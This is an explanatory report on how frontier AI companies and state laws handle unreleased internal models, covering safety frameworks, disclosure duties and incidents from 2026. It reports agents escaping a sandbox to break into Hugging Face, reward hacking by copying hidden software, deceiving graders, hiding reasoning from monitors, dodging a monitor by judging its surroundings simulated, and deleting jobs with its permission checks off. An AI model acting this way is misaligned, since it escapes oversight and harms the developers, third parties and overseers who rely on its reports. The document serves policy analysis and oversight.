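The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how models pick up bad habits in training. OpenAI found that one agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, had gained access to the hidden original and copied it. The training program rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating increased over the training runs that led to the research model. When OpenAI shut that model down, it also stopped training and running models derived from it, a precaution that makes sense only if the model's faults may pass to them.

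Research results are the third route, and METR measured their combined effect at Anthropic in an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The models behind the acceleration were Model 2 and two successors, Models 3 and 4, which Anthropic had finished training by October and had not released.

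Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews and is far larger than the change in the index, so it is a poor guide to overall progress. But if METR is even roughly right, unreleased models are causing the next models to reach the public sooner.

None of this proves that an unreleased model has passed something harmful into a product. Anthropic's Risk Report considers whether a model might plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successors' training data, and argues that current models can't do either covertly. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert abilities might recognise that it is being tested.

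In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, though it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So those internal models may have posed little risk, at least from automated R&D. But that doesn't show that keeping them internal made them safe, or that a much stronger model would be safe under the same arrangements.

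### How quickly a company can stop

Internal use has a good defense even if not everything stays inside the company. When few people use a model and the company watches them closely, it can pause the model as soon as something goes wrong, without cutting off customers or having to worry about copies held by outsiders. OpenAI paused its long-horizon model this way, then fixed it and brought it back.

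A developer can also switch off a model that is on sale, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but this is much more disruptive to customers and to the developer than switching off an internal model. A company therefore has less reason to hesitate over an internal model, though it still has some if its engineers really have become many times more productive with it.

How well the reply works depends on how soon the company notices a problem. The times below come from OpenAI, Anthropic and The Next Web.

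| Episode | Time before the company understood the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | About two weeks, ended by an outside tip | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 12 days from the escape on 8 July, with earlier warnings from May | Containment began the same day; OpenAI shut down the last related checkpoint it found on 29 July |
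| Anthropic's first three incidents | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review began |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months | The test had ended long before |

The companies were slow to notice and then mostly quick to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the company found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. It fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

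Anthropic was not looking for the incidents until it began its review, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations that it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to the company that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Mowshowitz raises the same point against the Risk Report, which relies on monitoring to catch a misbehaving model.

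Both companies have since strengthened their monitoring, so the record of early 2026 may understate what they could catch now. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that reasoning as correct.

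Pausing a model also does not reverse what it has already done. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but OpenAI could not undo the break-in by switching off the agents. If an internal model has written code for products or data for its successors, the company has to find that work and decide what to remove. A model used only internally is still easier to turn off than one whose weights have been published. This supports the claim that a model is safer inside the company than on the open market, but it does not show that the risk is low.

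### The debate in November 2026

By late 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their newest models could ever go on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on the market and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Mills also reports that the Claude model behind November's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was an unreleased research version.

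One proposal discussed was to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and use them only inside the company. The other was to stop training new models. Insiders disagreed about whether the technical problems were fixable.

Mills's sources said that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, and neither company has published the tests they describe. OpenAI's August report describes milder behavior by the models in the Hugging Face incident. Those models had tried to deceive automated graders, but their reasoning showed this openly, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. Both accounts may be accurate, since Mills's sources were describing the most advanced models several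 months later.

Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. OpenAI's answer, as Mills reports it, covers when models come out but not what the company does with them before then.

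Anthropic's statement fits the evidence from its own incidents and reveals a weakness in the proposal to keep future models internal. Keeping a model internal would prevent most misuse by customers, but Mills's sources were worried that the companies cannot control the models, which is a problem wherever a model runs. That problem might even get worse, because staff would be working with a stronger model and would have no launch deadline for making it safe.

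Ending training addresses the problem of control more directly, but the existing models would remain, and one company cannot stop the others. When OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said a temporary pause by one company would not be enough. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, he called on governments to stop the creation of such systems. A company that stopped alone would also lose the chance to study the models it fears, while its competitors kept building them.

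Some people favour a compromise in which the strongest models stay with the companies and outsiders get their benefits through narrower products. Business Today describes these as enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications that would not expose the model's full capabilities. OpenAI already does something similar when it publishes proofs from a model that nobody outside the company can use. Such products would limit what customers could ask for but would do little about a model that misbehaves inside the company. The same article reports researchers' warning that internal testing and use also carry risks.

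### Concentration and secrecy

Even if internal-only use were perfectly secure, only the staff of a few companies would be able to use the most capable AI systems. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that companies might start routinely keeping their best models for themselves.

Through limited release, Anthropic and OpenAI already help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Under internal-only use, no outsider would get the model. The companies would also keep any advantage it gave them in building its successor, so their lead could grow even though no competitor or customer had used the model.

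Supporters of published weights want no single company to control who uses a model. Publishing the weights would remove one kind of concentrated control, but nobody could then withdraw a dangerous model. The objection to internal-only use is a stronger argument for outside oversight than for releasing every model.

Secrecy makes that oversight harder. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Governments and the public may therefore be planning for slower progress than the companies are seeing.

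Outsiders know about Models 3 and 4 because Anthropic chose to give METR access. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

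His argument is reasonable, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But it would justify withholding more as the models improve, which is when outsiders most need the information. An independent evaluator can partly resolve this conflict by seeing the evidence and publishing only its conclusions, provided that the company cannot suppress them. But an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it, though the company did neither.

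Elected officials have had less success. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised environment. In his September letter, he complained that the company's reply did not address the question. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that, after the Axios article, he said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.

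## What company safety policies require of unreleased models

Anthropic made most of its disclosures about Model 2 under the Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that it wrote for itself. OpenAI has a similar policy called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each framework sets out which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given threshold.

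A promise in a company's safety policy may take effect during training, when the model reaches a capability threshold, when staff start using it for the company's work, when outsiders get access to it, or on a set date. A promise that takes effect only at release never applies to a model that stays inside the company.

### What triggers each duty

The three companies use the word "deployment" differently. Anthropic does not define it in version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, but makes different promises about "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" models. OpenAI gives examples, which include every frontier model it plans to offer outside the company and any important agent that it uses only internally and that is much more capable than earlier systems. Google DeepMind's policy mainly covers external launches, but for one group of capabilities it also covers large-scale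 internal deployment.

The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind below follow their framework texts of April and September 2025, which either company may since have amended.

| Company | Promise | Trigger | If the model is never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card | Release, including limited release | No card is due |
| Anthropic | Risk Report | Calendar: every three to six months | Included if it is in internal use on the cut-off date and Anthropic judges it significantly riskier than models in earlier reports |
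| Anthropic | Separate risk analysis of one model | Public deployment of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal one is significantly riskier | Due within 30 days of the finding |
| Anthropic | Delay of development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Capability threshold, if Anthropic also has a clear lead over competitors | Applies |
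| OpenAI | Capability tests and safeguards before deployment | Deployment of a system that may reach a new threshold; safeguards at the High level | Applies to important internal agents |
| OpenAI | Safeguards during development | Capability threshold: the Critical level | Applies |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case before an external launch | Capability threshold and launch | Does not apply |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case before large-scale internal deployment | Capability threshold for AI research, and internal use on a large scale | Applies if use is large enough |
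| Google DeepMind | Stronger protection of the weights | Capability threshold | Applies |

### A model that Anthropic never releases

Anthropic publishes a system card each time it releases a model. It published one for Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use, so in practice a limited release is enough to prompt a card. Model 2 has no outside users, and Anthropic may never publish a card for it.

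The Risk Report is meant to fill this gap. Anthropic wrote in the first one, its February *Risk Report* (2026), that it had considered all its models, "including those we run only internally". But its promise to include internal models covers only those it decides could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, these include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

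Anthropic may therefore have had no duty to tell the public about Model 2, which it described as only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. It almost certainly had no duty to mention Model 1, which is broadly similar to models it had already disclosed. The policy lets the company add models voluntarily without taking on further obligations. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions. Most of them will probably never appear in any report.

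The standard of comparison has also changed since February. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to cover an internal model if its risks went significantly beyond those of the company's public models. By version 3.4, the comparison was with any model in a previous Risk Report, including internal ones. Now that Model 2 has appeared in a report, Anthropic must include its successor only if it is significantly riskier than Model 2. A series of small steps could take internal models far beyond the public ones without any single step requiring Anthropic to report the new model. The rule on fully autonomous research limits this, but Anthropic decides when a model's work is fully autonomous.

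The triggers for internal models also leave out chemical and biological weapons, which the policy does cover for public models. The omission makes sense if only trusted employees can use an internal model. But the gap in the filters for Anthropic's contractors shows that an internal model can have many users, or users who aren't trusted.

Once a model is in a Risk Report, Anthropic has to publish its evidence on the model's capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to follow the practices it describes or report noteworthy changes, so the description becomes something of a standard for internal use.

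The August report gives details that a system card would not normally contain. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, one automated monitor checked 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The cyber incidents behind the higher risk rating had occurred in that other traffic. In another case, an employee's agent, which no monitor covered, started further agents with their permission checks switched off. Staff found out when one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster.

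#### Between Risk Reports

According to The Next Web's dates, the August report came out 30 days after its 15 July cut-off, the longest gap Anthropic allows itself. The company introduced this allowance in version 3.4, a week before the cut-off, but it still promises information about its models "at the time of publication" in that version's introduction.

Anthropic left a month out of its report so that it could be thorough without adding recent events at short notice. That is reasonable for such a long document, but a lot happened in that month. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and on 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet.

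Anthropic took the incidents into account anyway and raised its rating for misalignment risk. Its policy permits it to add newer information but does not guarantee that this information is complete. A new internal model could therefore have come into use between 15 July and 14 August without appearing in the August report.

If Anthropic had begun using a new model internally on 16 July, it could have left the model out of the August report. The next report is not due until mid-February 2027, so Anthropic could have used the model for about seven months before a scheduled report covered it. If it stopped using the model before the next cut-off, the policy, read literally, would not require any scheduled report to cover the model.

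Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier, which closes part of this gap. But staff may have been using the model for some time before Anthropic makes that determination. Models 3 and 4 fall in this period, and the public learned of them through METR, months before the next Risk Report was due.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview is an example of a separate analysis. It came out on 7 April, the day the company announced the model. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it did not think dangerous at this level of capability but which would be unacceptable with stronger models. Because the public could not use Mythos Preview, Anthropic left out risks from outside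 use and considered only what the model might do inside the company, which is the most important part of the analysis for an unreleased model.

### What METR found in the February report

An outside reviewer can check a company's reasoning even when the public cannot see the evidence. Anthropic must arrange a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and also omits information a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment, and so far it has mostly invited reviews that it was not required to arrange.

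In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. This is the risk that AI speeds up science, and AI development in particular, faster than society can cope with. METR agreed with the rating in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it.

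Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer.

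Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that only people with worrying answers got a follow-up, which could make the results look more reassuring, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. METR (2026) published two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey, and recommended that readers use the original.

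Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR also raised the more basic objection that AI could speed up progress dramatically before that point, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR accepted the rating largely because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because customers had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. A model that never leaves the company has no such record of customer use. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 internal and offered the same survey as evidence, METR would have had much less reason to agree.

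The review also came late. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Its conclusions did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily by then. Anthropic could again veto publication, but METR wants future vetoes limited to removing sensitive details.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

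Tying safety requirements to a model's release makes sense when the main danger is a malicious customer. It works badly for a model that can attack hardened systems by itself, because such a model could do great damage before release if a thief or a single employee misused it, or during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

A developer usually learns how capable a model is by training and testing it, so by the time tests show that a model is Critical, some of the development that needed safeguards has already happened. To comply fully with the rule, a company has to strengthen its controls when it only suspects that a model may reach that level.

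In August, OpenAI paused some of its work because GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, weeks before any customer had access. A rule that began at release would have required nothing at that stage. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it still began selling the model within days. A Critical rating therefore requires OpenAI to protect a model earlier but does not keep it off the market.

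It is harder to tell whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. As of the April 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt further development until it had. A partial pause would satisfy that promise only if OpenAI had worked out those safeguards by August.

#### The September pause and the November rules

A second pause followed on 20 September. According to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, an internal research model had broken through barriers meant to isolate it from outside networks, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The Press Trust of India reported at the time that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It added that the pause also covered other use of these models with tools,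 which would mean OpenAI stopped some internal deployment as well as research.

OpenAI began this pause because of something a model did, whereas the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework are based on what models can do. If the models involved were at the Critical level, OpenAI arguably had to stop, because a safeguard required during development had just failed. If they were below that level, OpenAI did more than the framework required.

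OpenAI published new safety measures on 18 November. It now requires frontier models to be trained in environments isolated from the internet, and it assesses risks at several stages of development, unwire.hk reports. Both rules cover models that OpenAI never intends to release, and the isolation rule applies whether or not a model's capabilities have been rated.

For unreleased models, this is an improvement over a duty that begins at deployment. But OpenAI also meant the test environment in July to be sealed, and its agents got out. The value of requiring isolation depends on whether the company can notice when isolation fails. The short public account of the rules does not explain how OpenAI will check that isolation is holding, or what result at an early stage would make it stop.

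### Google DeepMind and large-scale internal use

Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, an argument with evidence that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. It first applied these reviews to external launches. In September 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its levels for AI research, because a model that can greatly accelerate or automate such research may be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it.

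The extension requires a safety case only if a model has reached one of the levels for AI research and the company uses it internally on a large scale. Google already appears to use Gemini 4 Argon on a large scale for its own coding, but that alone would not require a safety case. A model that has reached one of the levels might not need one either if only a small team uses it.

The second possibility is more worrying because a small team can run thousands of agents. Computing power or the number of agents would measure scale better than the number of people, but the framework does not appear to set a threshold for either, and Google can decide for itself when internal use counts as large.

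Google's rule for internal use is also narrower than its rule for external launches. Google planned to give its own teams a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. A model past the cyber threshold would need a safety case before an external launch, but the extension of that requirement to internal deployment concerns AI research and does not mention cyberattacks. Security measures for model weights fill part of the gap, since they depend on a model's capabilities and apply wherever Google uses the model. They make theft harder but do not address misuse by staff.

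### Companies that amend their own rules

Critics object that these duties bind companies very little, because the companies write them, interpret them and can change them. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they propose changes to the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

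Five versions of Anthropic's safety policy took effect between late February and early July 2026, compared with four in the previous two and a half years. Anthropic's website lists the changes up to version 3.3 (Anthropic, 2026), and the policy includes a log of every change.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Replaced a pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards; introduced public roadmaps and Risk Reports | Weaker limits on training, more disclosure |
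| 3.1 | 2 April | Specified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Excludes a reading that would be easier to meet |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request external reviews and gave it approval over the reviewers | Stronger oversight |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refined the rules for separate analyses | A narrower threshold, in Mowshowitz's view |
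| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the research threshold again; allowed the 30-day gap; required disclosure of redactions; limited the guaranteed audience for the full report to 200 employees | Mixed |

The February change mattered most for unreleased models. In version 2.2, Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. That promise applied from training onwards, so it covered models that would never be released. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model past its research threshold. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether it has such a lead. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important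 decisions.

Some later changes also came at convenient moments. Version 3.1 specified that doubling researchers' productivity would not cross the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and reported a fourfold productivity gain among its staff, which might have crossed the threshold under the excluded reading. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, which is plausible because the earlier text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, rather than to researchers' productivity. Still, the company was free to choose between the readings when it already knew what the model could do.

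Version 3.4 dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it wants to reserve for the start of runaway self-improvement. A steady pace suggests that no runaway has begun, but the decision also means that a company could depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

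The threshold's exact definition may soon matter. One way to cross it is for the pace of progress to double, plausibly in part because of AI. METR's autumn estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is just below twofold, and its plausible range extends well above that. If Anthropic finds that its models have crossed the threshold, a heavily redacted Risk Report will need an external review, and the commitment to delay development could apply. Anthropic itself decides whether they have crossed, and it also calculates the capability index behind METR's estimate.

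In its defence, Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also says its old policy led it to introduce stronger safeguards in May 2025 and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

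Companies also have a practical reason to amend their thresholds. They write the first version before anyone has seen the capability it describes, so some will turn out to be wrong. Mowshowitz accepts that a company that could never loosen its rules would write only loose ones, but he thinks companies change their rules too readily, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He now expects them to rewrite a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on a real danger even if their rules miss it. He considers their recent release decisions good.

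Not all of the 2026 changes favour Anthropic, and the company published each one, so outsiders can compare the versions. It has also promised a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its procedures, though not on whether its judgements were right. The objection is strongest against duties that begin only when the company "determines" something, such as that an internal model is significantly riskier than its predecessors. If Anthropic never makes that determination, it has broken no promise, and outsiders have no breach to cite.

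Safety requirements are easier to enforce through embarrassment when they have deadlines. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work.

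## What the law counts as deployment

A company that ignores its own safety framework may now be breaking the law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish such frameworks and comply with them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Under all four laws, some duties begin only when a company "deploys" a model or places it on the market. The legal meanings of these terms differ from the companies' usage, so a model that its developer calls unreleased may already count as deployed.

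### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party the model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places additional duties on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

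Use by a company's own staff, however heavy, is therefore not deployment in California. Stix and colleagues call such use internal deployment, but the term in SB 53 is "internal use". Limited release does count as deployment, so Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview in the legal sense when it gave the model to Project Glasswing's partners.

METR's access to internal models should fall under the exception, because its purpose was evaluation. The customers testing Mythos before the March leak are a harder case. They were helping Anthropic assess the model but presumably also trying it out for their own businesses, and SB 53 has no test for deciding which purpose is primary.

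#### What a company owes only when it deploys

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report gives information such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

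SB 53 may therefore have required Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which was also company practice, if the model's training exceeded the computing threshold. The law doesn't require such a report for Model 2, which has no outside users.

A developer must also produce a report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. Its framework must explain how it decides which changes are substantial, so the developer largely determines when this requirement applies.

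#### What a company owes for internal use

California requires large developers to publish frameworks that describe how they review risks when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The frameworks must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The state leaves most of the content to the companies, but a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

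SB 53 does not define "extensively", so companies have much the same freedom to interpret it as Google has with "large-scale" internal deployment.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. Under this wording, a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework partly closes this gap, because a company that promises in it to assess a model before wide internal use must keep that promise and will then have an assessment to report.

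These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot request them to find out whether the state knew about Model 2 before Anthropic's August Risk Report.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The definition covers "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a model stored unused on a server can still pose a catastrophic risk under the law, for example if someone could steal it.

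SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, whether or not the models have been released. A company could break this rule by calling an unreleased model harmless when its own tests suggest otherwise, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 would cover a false statement about release plans, such as "We have no plans to release this model," only if it also misled people about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it.

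The law protects some employees who raise concerns about unreleased models. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report a substantial danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include journalists, so Mills's sources at Anthropic or OpenAI would have had clearer protection under SB 53 if they had gone to the state instead of Axios.

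#### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a reportable incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use, so legislators expected some incidents to involve models unavailable outside the company.

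However, the most serious incident publicly known so far, the Hugging Face break-in, probably does not meet the definition. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the break-in caused nothing close to $1 billion in known damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

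The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. It is debatable whether the behavior of OpenAI's agents fits this category. They had tried to fool automated graders during a test of their hacking skills, which was not designed to elicit deception, so the exclusion may not apply. But a grader that marks answers is arguably neither a control nor a monitor.

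### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, defines "deploy" in the same words as SB 53 and has the same exception for development and evaluation. Its requirements for the framework and the transparency report are also nearly identical to SB 53's. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

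Some differences between New York's and California's laws matter for models kept inside a company. A large developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it can choose any reasonable schedule. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine, or learn enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. Its penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation.

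New York also imposes a duty that begins before deployment. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and people officials can contact. The statute does not specifically require a list of models, so the state may not know which ones a developer has, although the office can ask for more information.

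The Act covers models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Act as applying to developers who make their models available in the state, which is narrower than the statute. If engineers in a Manhattan office use an internal model every day, the model is arguably operating in New York even if no customer there can buy it. A model built and used entirely in San Francisco would be outside the Act until the company also developed, deployed or operated it in New York.

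Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes California's law as its model. A transparency report is again due before or at deployment (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois also has a filing rule like New York's, which forbids a covered developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Because the rule lists developing and operating separately from deploying, "deploy" most likely means the same as in California and does not cover a company's own use.

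Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state's emergency agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

Illinois goes furthest in requiring a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's framework requirements and examines its internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address risks from internal use, so from 2028 an outside auditor will have a legal reason to ask how a company handles models it has never released. However, the company still writes the framework that the auditor checks.

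The starting dates are less tidy than the effective dates suggest, especially in Illinois.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report at deployment | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Unclear: McDermott gives 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Unclear: 2027 or 2028 |
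| Reports of critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026; within 15 days | 1 January 2027; within 72 hours | Probably 1 January 2027; within 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | 1 January 2028 at the earliest |

The start dates are uncertain because law firms summarise the Illinois phase-in differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules in 2027 and the framework and audit in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, also puts transparency reporting in 2028. DLA Piper mentions a later start only for the audits. A careful developer would prepare for the earlier date.

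### The EU AI Act

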